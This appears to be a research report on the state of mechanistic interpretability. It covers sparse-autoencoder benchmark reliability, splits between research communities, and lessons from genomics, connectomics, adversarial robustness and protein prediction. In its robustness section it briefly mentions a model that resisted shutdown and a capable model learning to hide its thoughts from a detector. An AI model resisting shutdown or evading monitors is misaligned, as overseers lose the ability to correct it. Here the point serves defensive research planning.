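David Chanin, one of SAEBench's many co-authors, checked six of its evaluations a year later. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The SAE hadn't changed, so any difference between the scores was noise. He then worked out how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them:

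smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores. The √2 accounts for noise in both SAEs' scores, and 2.78 is the multiplier that gives 95 per cent confidence with five runs. On the steadiest version of sparse probing, where scores averaged 0.8, s was 0.002, so a difference of 0.008 is enough to distinguish two SAEs. On TPP with 50 features switched off, s was 0.021, so two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 even though the average score was only 0.094.

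Some metrics had worse faults than noise. When Chanin switched off 500 features at a time, SCR and TPP scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. He also compared 35 trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features, using a perfect dictionary made from those features as a reference. At its usual setting, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. TPP had practically no correlation with how well an SAE recovered the true features. Sparse probing tracked true quality much better, but nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on its easiest tasks, so it couldn't separate good SAEs from very good ones.

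The most worrying result is that the benchmark mostly failed to distinguish between slightly different SAEs. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and only 7 of 34 scores differed between the versions by clearly more than chance would produce. On several of the other scores, a different version won in each of the three rounds of training. SAE research mostly advances by changes of about this size, with each paper building on the last winner. A researcher who ran the benchmark once could easily have published a version that won by luck.

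Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, which would remove two of the Matryoshka design's five first places. The design still ranks first on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, so its advantage may well be real. The most reliable metric uses 113 datasets, while the original version of sparse probing used 5. Better benchmarks seem to need a lot of this kind of patient work, which a larger field could easily supply.

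### Benchmarks for circuits and steering

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, covers circuits as well as features. According to Barez and colleagues, it tests different methods on the same tasks and measures how well each finds the components that cause the model's behaviour. For circuits, it measures faithfulness, which is roughly how well the circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour, and combines the scores across tasks.

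A circuit with a high faithfulness score can still be wrong, because models often have several ways to reach the same answer. The circuit may capture the main one while components outside it handle unusual cases, which would barely affect an average score.

AxBench, by Wu and colleagues (also 2025), scores how well different methods steer a model's output towards a given concept. Chanin reports that SAEs did worse than two simple alternatives. One was to ask for the concept in the prompt. The other was to take the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and add the difference to the model's activations.

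AxBench is useful to anyone who wants to steer a model, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone understands the model, since a good prompt can score highest without revealing anything about the computations inside. A low steering score for SAEs also doesn't show whether they are good for forming hypotheses, which is how several researchers now use them.

### Five kinds of evidence

Separate benchmarks for SAEs, circuits and steering make it hard to compare an SAE with a circuit. Barez and colleagues therefore propose judging every interpretability claim on five dimensions:

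| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the components that the method ranks as important really have large effects? | Correlation between the ranking and the effect of changing each component |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of prompts on which the components make a clear difference |
| Stability | Would another seed, setting or wording give the same finding? | Overlap between the features that two training runs find |
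| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Performance after switching the components off |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much better people predict the model's answers with it than without |

Many SAE results would do badly if judged on stability. Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30 per cent of features reappeared when they retrained the same SAE with a different seed.

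Causal validity shows why one number is rarely enough. Barez and colleagues define two of its measures roughly as follows:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally completes 80 per cent of a set of sentences correctly. It completes 20 per cent without the circuit and 60 per cent with only the circuit, so necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75. Suppose the model also has a backup that does the same job. It then still completes 80 per cent without the circuit, so necessity drops to 0, while sufficiency stays at 0.75. A paper that reported only necessity would make the circuit look irrelevant, and one that reported only sufficiency would make it seem to explain most of the model's performance. A newcomer who read both papers would think they disagreed, although both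 would be accurate.

Barez and colleagues also complain that papers often show carefully chosen examples, leave out obvious baselines and failures, and favour explanations that people find convincing over ones that match the model. Their protocol asks researchers to define the behaviour and the criteria for success first, compare the method with simple alternatives, repeat it with different seeds, and report all five dimensions, including the bad results.

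The protocol has drawbacks, as they acknowledge. Testing everything takes a lot of resources, studies with human participants are slow, and the pass marks are somewhat arbitrary. A field that adopted the protocol would probably publish fewer papers per researcher, but it could still make more progress.

Barez and colleagues cite several papers from 2026 that similarly call for interpretability claims to be falsifiable (precise enough for an experiment to prove them wrong) and reproducible. Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a shared platform for tracking and auditing claims across papers. Barez and colleagues describe these proposals as still largely conceptual.

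### How a fixed score speeds research up and narrows it

Much of machine learning has grown around benchmarks, which have clear advantages for a growing field. A student with no reputation can show that a new method beats a famous laboratory's. Strangers can build on each other's best methods without agreeing on a theory. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to take at most an hour or two per SAE, so fifty groups could each test an idea in the same week. In the idea production function, quick and trustworthy comparisons would raise the duplication exponent λ, since more of the work done in parallel would add up.

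A shared benchmark speeds up progress only if its score measures the right thing. If it doesn't, everyone can end up optimizing for the same wrong goal, as happened with reconstruction scores. SAEBench partly corrected that mistake, but it can only compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so researchers who think activations are the wrong thing to decompose can't enter their methods.

Practical benchmarks narrow research in a different way. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability has to do the extra work of looking inside a model and then compete with methods that don't. On this view, research survives if it beats rival methods, whether or not it produces any understanding. The worry is reasonable for basic research, which may take years to become useful, but it is a weak reason not to benchmark a method that already has thousands of users and a specific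 promised use. When DeepMind's team finally compared SAEs with a linear probe, they saved other people from relying on the wrong tool.

A single good benchmark is also unusually hard to build for interpretability. Researchers can check predicted protein shapes against laboratory measurements, but nobody has the true list of a language model's features. Artificial data and planted objectives, as in the auditing game, supply a known answer but may not resemble what researchers need to find in a real model. For now, the best the field can do is probably to use several tests with different faults and retire each one once people learn to exploit its faults.

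### Two communities studying the same models

The lack of common tests was worse because two groups of researchers were working on the same problem with little contact. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an older group of university researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who began interpreting language models about five years before the mechanistic group. The NLP researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the leading NLP conference had a track for interpretability. Many members of the mechanistic group joined from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, because they thought that AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding it could help.

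The newer group shared its work mainly on forums and chat servers. Some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help companies build more dangerous systems. Others wanted more contact with academics. Many NLP researchers didn't know the forum discussions existed, and the mechanistic researchers may have taken their absence as a lack of interest.

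Blog posts are fast, and an author can correct one the same day. But a journal or conference would often have sent the work to a reviewer who knew the older literature, and the cost of missing that reviewer shows in the complaints that followed. Neel Nanda's guide of 2022 credited activation patching, a standard way of testing what a component does by copying its activations from one prompt to another, to a paper from the same year. Other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Popular tutorials began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so beginners had little chance of noticing. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a paper by Dan Hendrycks and others had ignored about five years of earlier work. (Hendrycks later became one of the sharpest critics of mechanistic interpretability, so neglect of the NLP literature wasn't confined to its supporters.)

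Repeating another community's mistakes harms progress more than failing to credit its work. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers found that badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A probe's high score therefore proved little unless researchers had also run the probe on a random baseline. SAEs became popular in 2023, and in 2026 Korznikov and colleagues reported that dictionaries of random features did as well as trained SAEs on several standard tests, including sparse probing and automated interpretability. If SAE researchers had routinely made that comparison from the start, they might have found the weakness years earlier with almost no extra work.

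### The case for the newer group

Mechanistic researchers replied that their work was different. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, they argued that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into models' behaviour. Nanda wrote in his guide that the field "feels distinct" from the rest of interpretability in its culture and research taste, among other things.

The newer group had a good case that its work on circuits was new. Olah's programme was new in computer vision, where interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. In language models, earlier researchers had described what single attention heads did, and the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads operate together. NLP researchers have since taken up the circuit approach. The case is much weaker for probing, steering and the study of individual neurons, which all have clear forerunners in NLP. Saphra and Wiegreffe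 conclude that, for language models, the newer group's goals and methods directly continued the existing field. They also credit the group with most of the subject's recent popularity.

### What the label covers

The word "mechanistic" has lost much of its precision along the way. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use:

- research that identifies the internal causes of a model's output
- any research that looks inside a model
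- research by members of the newer community
- all research on interpreting AI, and language models in particular

A linguist who traces a causal pathway through a model qualifies under the first meaning but not the third. The third does include someone on the forums who only labels features, though that work may not qualify under the first. The researcher Jacob Andreas remarked that the difference seemed to be mainly in the authors' social networks.

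Researchers had a financial reason to adopt the label anyway. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A funder who wants to expand "mechanistic interpretability" should therefore specify which meaning of the term it intends. Otherwise some of the money will go to researchers who rename their projects without changing the work.

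### Whether the split has narrowed

Language-model researchers in the two groups now work together much more than they used to. Organisers of mechanistic workshops invite long-standing NLP researchers to speak, and mechanistic researchers sat on a panel at BlackboxNLP in 2023. Saphra, who described the split in 2024, is a co-author of the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, along with researchers from universities, companies and AI safety organisations.

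The gap between mechanistic interpretability and the rest of AI research seems wider. *Unboxing the Black Box*, by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, reports that academia has not broadly adopted the term. Their search of Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, found 960 works on "interpretable machine learning" from 2024, but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with machine learning. The database misses blog posts, and many authors do mechanistic work under another name, so the true ratio is less extreme. Still, most of the literature on how scientists judge explanations comes from outside the mechanistic community. In 2025 a forum reader was still asking why the community mostly ignored that literature, and why it had taken so long for anyone to draw attention to the failures of SAEs.

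The merged communities could also split again. Saphra and Wiegreffe warn that the AI safety community may one day turn away from interpretability, leaving the field with fewer researchers and less money. Researchers who came from NLP would be more likely to stay, which is a reason for safety funders to support them now.

### Whether the field has a paradigm

People often call mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Before a field has one, researchers disagree about the basics. Once it has one, they can use it to solve puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. As results that don't fit the paradigm accumulate, the field enters a crisis, researchers question its assumptions, and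 a new paradigm eventually replaces the old one.

Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers who first proposed using SAEs on language models, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field has had a paradigm all along. He thinks it inherited nearly all its ideas from computational neuroscience and earlier work on artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things and that one representation can spread across many neurons, and they studied neurons by finding what activates them most and by switching off parts of the brain.

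Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly studied individual neurons, until they found neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second began in 2022 and produced SAEs, but he thinks it entered a crisis in 2025. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, and large ones split them into pieces. He suggests that DeepMind's disappointing tests finally triggered the crisis.

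Sharkey's own candidate for a solution is parameter decomposition, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. Researchers look for components that add up exactly to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible needed for any one input. For example, one component might hold the knowledge that the sky is blue, and switching it off shouldn't affect a question about arithmetic. Because the components add up to the original weights, the decomposition leaves out no part of the model. But Sharkey says the methods don't yet work reliably on large models and are too early to count as a third wave.

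Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, answered that this sounded much like the current approach with weights in place of activations. He rewrote Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter", and it still more or less worked. Another reply to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* raised the more practical doubt that researchers might explain many small components and be left with one large one that they can't explain, which would resemble the SAE's reconstruction error.

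Other readers disputed the history. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that scientists in almost every field turn something up or down and watch what changes, so sharing that method doesn't prove a shared paradigm. Sharkey himself allows that the field could look pre-paradigmatic if one treats it as a branch of machine learning. A commenter called TsviBT asked what word people should use for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm, and someone suggested saying that it lacks good paradigms. By that point, both sides agreed that the field has a common stock of ideas and that those ideas aren't good enough.

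### What this implies for adding people now

Shai asked whether any of this should change what researchers do, and Sharkey said he wasn't sure. It probably matters, though, to someone deciding how many people to fund, and what kind.

If the current ideas are good enough for normal science, the field can grow quickly, because beginners can work in parallel and everyone agrees on what a solution would look like. The free tutorials and trained dictionaries suit this kind of growth well.

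The case for recruiting people with different assumptions is strongest in a crisis, when a funder would do better to support fewer of them for longer. Even then, the funder shouldn't abandon existing methods, since Sharkey thinks they can still produce real progress and cites recent work on circuit tracing as an example.

If the field has never had a usable paradigm, nobody knows which skills it needs. Recruiting a few people each from statistics, linguistics and neuroscience would then be more likely to help than training several hundred more SAE specialists, and making short-term commitments would be wiser than founding new institutes.

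The evidence best fits the description of a field in crisis. Researchers share too many tools and concepts for a field that hasn't yet established its basics, but they can't define a feature, and their most popular benchmark often can't show which of two similar SAEs is better. Practical work, such as improving a classifier for harmful prompts, depends much less on which description is right.

People who check other people's results would help in all of these situations. Chanin's single-author audit may keep many groups from choosing designs based on two faulty metrics. Such work rarely attracts as much attention as a new method, so few researchers will choose it unless someone pays for it.

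## What growth did in other technical fields

Several technical fields have already grown in the way Amodei wants interpretability to grow. Four are well documented: sequencing the human genome, mapping neural wiring (connectomics), defending image classifiers against deliberate attack (adversarial robustness) and predicting protein shapes. As in interpretability, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of headcount, but their histories show that much depended on whether researchers agreed on a goal and could check their results.

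Chris Olah has compared interpretability with neuroscience, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini has compared AI alignment with adversarial robustness. The comparisons with genome sequencing and protein prediction are this report's own, and so is the extension of Carlini's argument to interpretability.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran from October 1990 to April 2003 and aimed to read the roughly 3 billion chemical letters of human DNA in order. This goal was unusually easy to state, and researchers could measure progress by counting the letters read. A second laboratory could check a stretch by reading it again. The work was also easy to divide, since one group of centres could read chromosome 22 while another read chromosome 21. Researchers from 20 universities and research centres in six countries took part, according to the US National Human Genome Research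 Institute (NHGRI).

The American budget for the Human Genome Project grew from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003. The yearly figures from the Department of Energy, which funded the project with the NIH, total $3.8 billion from 1988 onwards. The original estimate was $3 billion, yet NHGRI reports that the project finished two years early and under budget. Inflation explains most of the discrepancy, because the official final cost of $2.7 billion is in 1991 dollars. These totals also cover much more than the human sequence, including new machines, research on ethics, and the genomes of yeast, worms, flies and mice.

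Most of the results came late. By the end of 1998 the two agencies had spent 49 per cent of the $3.8 billion, but the laboratories had finished less than a tenth of the human sequence. At that rate, the whole sequence would have cost more than $18 billion. The early money had gone into maps of the chromosomes, better methods and practice on smaller genomes. Then faster machines arrived, and a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, which gave the public centres a strong reason to hurry. Their 1998 target was 25 cents per finished letter, and by 2003 they were paying less than 9 cents.

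Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that interpretability has produced no return on a decade of investment. The same argument would have seemed just as convincing against the Human Genome Project in 1998, but the project's supporters could answer it by showing how many DNA bases remained to be sequenced and that the cost of sequencing each one was falling. Supporters of interpretability can't give comparable figures for how much work remains or what it will cost.

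The project also had unusually strict rules on sharing data. In 1996 the leaders of the sequencing centres met in Bermuda and agreed to put any assembled stretch of more than about 1,000 letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Scientists normally keep data until they have published a paper about it. Under these rules, a laboratory hunting for a disease gene could use a new stretch the next day, and each centre could see what the others had already sequenced. In the idea production function, this probably raised the duplication exponent λ. *Human Genome Project*, NHGRI's fact sheet, also credits the project with increasing support for open data.

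The cost of sequencing fell fastest after the Human Genome Project had ended. NHGRI estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001, $7 million in late 2007 and less than $8,000 in late 2011. For several years the cost fell much faster than the cost of computing, even though the chip industry was far larger. Companies developed most of the new sequencing machines, which read millions of short fragments at once. The public project helped these companies because short fragments are much easier to assemble when they can be compared with a finished genome. From 2004, NHGRI also funded research into cheaper methods. Nobody knows how much later cheap sequencing would have arrived without the project.

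Even so, biologists couldn't tell from the sequence how the genome works. They found only 20,000 to 25,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins, far fewer than many had expected, and they are still working out what much of the remaining DNA does. The sequence also wasn't quite complete. It covered over 90 per cent of the genome, and researchers read the last stretches only in 2022.

An SAE's dictionary of features resembles the genome sequence in that more money can produce a longer list without explaining what the items on it do together. Human DNA has a fixed number of letters, so a funder could pay to finish sequencing it. But the number of features depends partly on how large a dictionary researchers choose to train, and nobody can yet say what would count as a complete list of a language model's features.

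### Connectomics

Connectomics aims to trace every neuron in a piece of nervous tissue and record which neurons connect to which, a goal almost as clear as the genome project's. Researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and follow every neuron from one slice to the next.

| Map | Year | Size | Connections | People, labour and money |
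|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 neurons | Over 7,000 | Four authors; more than ten years, with tracing by hand |
| Brain of an adult fruit fly | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | About 50 million | Nearly 300 researchers; 33 person-years spent correcting automatic tracing |
| One cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | About 500 million | More than 150 researchers; about $100 million |

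The fly has 461 times as many neurons as the worm, and extra staff alone could not have mapped them. Correcting the fly map took 33 person-years, or about 28 minutes per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. The researchers could work that fast because AI software had already done most of the tracing. A mouse's whole brain has about 70 million neurons, so correcting a map of it at the same rate would take more than 16,000 person-years, and longer in practice because mouse neurons have longer branches. Software that made half as many mistakes would save roughly 8,000 of those person-years, so a few good engineers may be worth more to this task than thousands of additional tracers.

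The fly team also shared the work effectively by letting other laboratories use the map before it was finished, on the understanding that they would help correct it. A scientist who studied hearing had a reason to correct the map of the neurons involved in hearing, and everyone else got the corrected version. Volunteers helped too. Interpretability researchers could use a similar arrangement for the feature labels in their shared dictionaries, since an AI system wrote many of those labels and nobody has checked them.

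Biologists have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but they still can't predict everything a worm does. The main reason is that the wiring leaves out much of what determines a neuron's behaviour. The map shows where two neurons connect, but it doesn't reliably show whether one excites or inhibits the other, or how strongly. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without using the mapped connections, and these chemicals can change what a whole circuit does. In 2023 researchers at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The wiring map predicted the responses poorly, partly because of such chemical signals.

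Living animals are also hard to measure. Neuroscientists can record many neurons at once, but usually only through a slow and indirect signal. They can't run the same brain twice from the same starting point, and the animal they map may differ from the one whose behaviour they studied. The mouse project dealt with the last problem by recording about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched films and then mapping the same piece of brain. This accounted for much of the project's value and expense.

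The fly's wiring map still supports some predictions about behaviour, particularly where the path from sensation to movement is short. Researchers used the map to build a simple simulation of the whole brain, which correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when the fly tastes sugar and that make it start feeding.

In a 2021 note, Olah listed several advantages that interpretability has over neuroscience. A model's weights give researchers its complete wiring, including the exact strength of every connection. They can read every activation, change any of them, and rerun the model on the same input with nothing else changed. Unlike neurons, a model's layers are not affected by diffusing chemicals. Anyone can download GPT-2 small in a few minutes and have a more complete description of it than biologists have of the worm after forty years.

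These advantages remove the obstacles that took up most of the money in connectomics, but researchers still have to work out what the parts do. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard methods from brain research on a simulation of the 6502, a simple processor from early home computers. They knew all of its connections and could record all of its transistors. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, some were necessary for the game *Donkey Kong* but not for two other games. These transistors carry out basic operations that the other games happen not to need, and the chip's designers didn't plan any part of it around a game, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors. Hiring more people to disable more transistors would only have produced more misleading results.

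Hendrycks and Hiscott observe in their AI Frontiers essay that few psychologists try to explain someone's behaviour by measuring what every neuron contributes. This is partly because psychologists can't take those measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can. The 6502 study supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument better, since Jonas and Kording had complete access to the processor and still learned little about how it works. The study also suggests that interpretability, which already has its wiring map, needs people with better ideas about how to use measurements more than it needs people to collect them.

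### Adversarial robustness

Around 2013, researchers discovered that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people didn't notice. Carlini's favourite example is a photograph of a cat that a model labels as guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build models that don't make such mistakes, and they agreed on a precise test. In its most popular version, the model has to sort small photographs from a collection called CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as cats and lorries, while an attacker alters them. The model passes on an image x only if

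f(x + δ) = the correct class, for every change δ in which no value moves by more than 8/255

Here f is the model, and 8/255 is about 3 per cent of the range from dark to bright. Robust accuracy is the share of images on which the model passes. Nobody can try every δ, so the public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four strong attacks. An ordinary model classifies about 95 per cent of unaltered images correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

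The table shows the best robust accuracy on this test and the number of papers on adversarial attacks and defences.

| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Papers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | |
| 2019 | 59.53% | |
| 2020 | 65.87% | More than 2,000 |
| 2021 | 66.56% | |
| 2023 | 71.07% | |
| 2024 | 75.28% | Over 9,000 |
| September 2026 | 75.28% | About 16,500 |

The scores up to 2023 come from a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website. The latest come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which examined all 98 defended models that RobustBench listed for this test and found none published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, also from 2026, ranks a different model first, with a score only about a point lower. Carlini's list of papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's automatic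 continuation of the list had added 2,806 more by 1 September 2026.

Between 2018 and 2020 the best score rose by 21.8 percentage points. Over the next six years the number of papers grew about eightfold, and the score rose by 9.4 points. This is the clearest case of output growing much faster than progress, but the table exaggerates the contrast. Most of the papers didn't try to raise this score. The recent ones cover malware detectors, drones, robots and attacks on chatbots. The count also includes any paper that Waseda's software rates as at least 40 per cent likely to belong. The score may also have stopped rising in 2024 partly because researchers had moved on to language models.

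The test also has a ceiling. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy grows with larger models and more data, and predicted that it would level off at about 90 per cent. They estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer matches its label. Researchers closed 47 per cent of the remaining gap to 90 per cent from 2018 to 2020, and 39 per cent of what was left from 2020 to 2024. This slowdown is much milder than the raw scores suggest.

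Some of the progress also came from computing power and data. The best model of 2023 trained on 50 million artificial images, a thousand times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Robustness also still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that the defended models' accuracy on these images is on average 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design. Papers on new defences seldom report this comparison.

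A large share of the effort went into defences that didn't work. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini breaks a defence that a leading security conference had recently published. Attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the image increase the model's error. When Carlini ran the paper's code, the attack made the model more accurate. He changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 5 per cent. The leaderboard also lists four defended models that score below 2 per cent, two of which appeared at leading machine-learning conferences.

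Carlini wrote in 2020 that many new defences only made it hard for an attack to follow the gradient, the same flaw that had undone a group of defences from 2018. The later papers included long explanations of why their defences didn't have this flaw, and those explanations were wrong. Having more authors and reviewers hadn't fixed the problem, perhaps because a paper that claims a new defence is easier to publish than one that checks it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, likewise blame a decade of slow progress on researchers who chased high scores with improvised defences and neglected rigorous evaluation.

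Carlini worries that all this happened on a problem that was unusually easy to check. He says he can tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, and he doesn't think anyone can do that for a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. People can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, whereas they can easily check whether a classifier has mislabelled a picture of a cat. An attacker can also type anything into a chatbot, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much each pixel can change. Researchers often use a second AI model to judge whether answers are harmful, but a defence that used the same model to block harmful answers would get a perfect score even if the model was often wrong.

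Interpretability has a similar circularity when one AI model describes a feature and another grades the description. Its claims are also harder to check than claims that a defence works, because no attack will reveal within two days that someone has mislabelled a circuit. The thousands of papers on robustness included many failures even though a quick and decisive check existed, so a rapid expansion of interpretability could easily do worse.

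Adversarial robustness differs from much of interpretability because a defence has to hold against the worst input an attacker can find. Many uses of interpretability, such as finding out why a model resisted shutdown, involve no attacker, and a partial explanation can help. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve adversarial robustness first. For interpretability, this would mean being careful with plans that depend on catching a capable model that is trying to hide its thoughts. A model that learned to avoid setting off a detector would be acting as an attacker, and the detector would need the robustness that image classifiers still lack.

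### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. For half a century, biologists tried to predict it from the amino acid sequence alone. In 2020, DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold did this almost as accurately as laboratory measurements for most of the proteins in a blind test. A small team got the credit, and two of its members shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but the team relied heavily on earlier work by others.

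Much of that work was in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured protein shapes. It opened in 1971 with seven and had about 170,000 by 2020. Journals and funders came to require scientists to deposit their results, so almost every laboratory contributed. The archive's managers put the average cost of measuring a shape at roughly $100,000, which brings the cost of the whole collection to about $17 billion. AlphaFold learned from these shapes. If 30 people worked on it for four years at $1 million each per year (a guess), the team cost $120 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data.

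The field also had a test that people trusted. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has taken place every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes a laboratory has measured but not yet published, and send out only the sequences. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors score them when the measurements are available. The main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the correct position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 60, 80, 90 and 98 per cent within these distances scores 82. Teams cannot tune their methods to unpublished shapes, and a team that has overestimated its method finds out within months.

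The contest and a growing archive weren't enough by themselves to make predictions accurate. Between 2006 and 2016 the archive tripled in size, but the best team's typical score on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40 or lower. DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2018 and scored close to 60. In 2020 a redesigned version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall. A score of about 90 is considered roughly equal to a laboratory measurement. By then, academic groups had found ways to infer which amino acids touch each other by comparing related proteins from many species, and had shown that neural networks could improve these methods. The comparisons depended on huge collections of sequences, which cheap DNA sequencing had made possible.

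So it makes little sense to divide the credit into percentages. The team needed the archive to train AlphaFold, and without CASP it would have had trouble convincing anyone, including itself, that the system worked. But both had existed for over twenty years before the team's first entry. DeepMind contributed people from several disciplines who worked together on a single goal for years, with plenty of computing power and no need to publish each small step, an arrangement that academic careers make difficult.

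David Baker's group at the University of Washington saw a short outline of AlphaFold at the end of 2020, and by the following summer it had published a system that came fairly close in accuracy. This suggests that a university group could eventually have reached a similar result without DeepMind, though it isn't clear how long that would have taken if nobody had first shown that it was possible.

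Interpretability has well-funded teams, but it has no archive of thousands of models with correct explanations of how they work, and no contest like CASP. The contest would be easier to arrange than the archive. Organisers could train models with planted objectives or known circuits, publish only the weights, and ask teams to predict what each model would do on inputs they hadn't seen. Anthropic's auditing game came close to this. Such a contest would be less trustworthy than CASP, because planted objectives may differ from those a model develops by itself, but it would have been a better guide than reconstruction scores.

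### Likenesses, differences and the choice of cases

| | Genome sequencing | Connectomics | Adversarial robustness | Protein prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed and countable | Fixed for each piece of tissue | Precise on the standard test, vague beyond it | Precise, with laboratory measurements to compare |
| Growth | US budget up fivefold, 1990–2003 | From 4 authors to consortia of hundreds | From 2,000 to about 16,500 papers since 2020 | Thousands of laboratories supplied data; a few dozen people built AlphaFold |
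| What researchers shared | Sequence, within a day | Maps, sometimes before completion | Models, attacks and a leaderboard | Measured shapes and a blind contest |
| Result | Finished early; costs kept falling | Complete maps, partial accounts of behaviour | Fast gains until 2020, slower ones since | Near-laboratory accuracy for most test proteins |
| Main limit | Speed and cost of machines | Labour for tracing, then missing information about activity | Hard problem, weak checking of defences | Lack of a good enough method until 2018–2020 |
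| Likeness to interpretability | Money can buy long lists of parts | A complete wiring map doesn't explain what the parts do | Papers can multiply while errors survive | A small team with good resources can move ahead quickly |
| Difference from interpretability | Everyone knew how much was left | Researchers can't read or change every signal | Anyone can run a decisive attack | Researchers had a large stock of correct answers |
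| Who compared it with AI research | New here | Olah, with interpretability | Carlini, with alignment; extended here | New here |

Three of these fields are famous mainly for what they achieved, which makes them a poor sample of fields that grew. If 40 fields received a large increase in funding and 4 reached their goals, a writer who chose the three best-known cases would find that all three had succeeded, although the true success rate was 10 per cent. Including adversarial robustness introduces the opposite bias, because it attracts attention as a cautionary tale.

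Heavy funding has not always produced the intended progress. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent over 50 billion yen between 1982 and 1992 trying to build computers that could reason, but it had little influence on later AI. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013, after its founder had promised a simulation of the human brain within a decade. It ended in 2023 at a cost of about €600 million, having produced useful tools and brain atlases but no such simulation. Both projects had ample money but no agreed way to measure progress towards their goals.

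The assessment also depends on when it is made. Someone drawing up this list in 2016 would probably have counted protein prediction among the disappointments, since its best scores had hardly improved in ten years. Robustness looked much more promising in 2020. Carlini recalls that the best scores had been rising steadily, and that extending the trend gave about 90 per cent by 2024, when he gave his talk.

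## AI systems as additional research labour

Interpretability researchers have begun to let AI systems do most of the work and to correct the results themselves, much as the researchers who mapped the fruit fly brain did. AI systems now label features, search for circuits and run experiments, so the number of researchers increasingly understates how much work the field can do. Whether a funder should pay for people or for computing power depends partly on how much more of the work researchers can hand over to AI.

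### Labelling features

The classic method of automated labelling dates from 2023 and is now outdated. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model, given only the label, predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. People design every step of this process, and the models only produce the labels and predictions.

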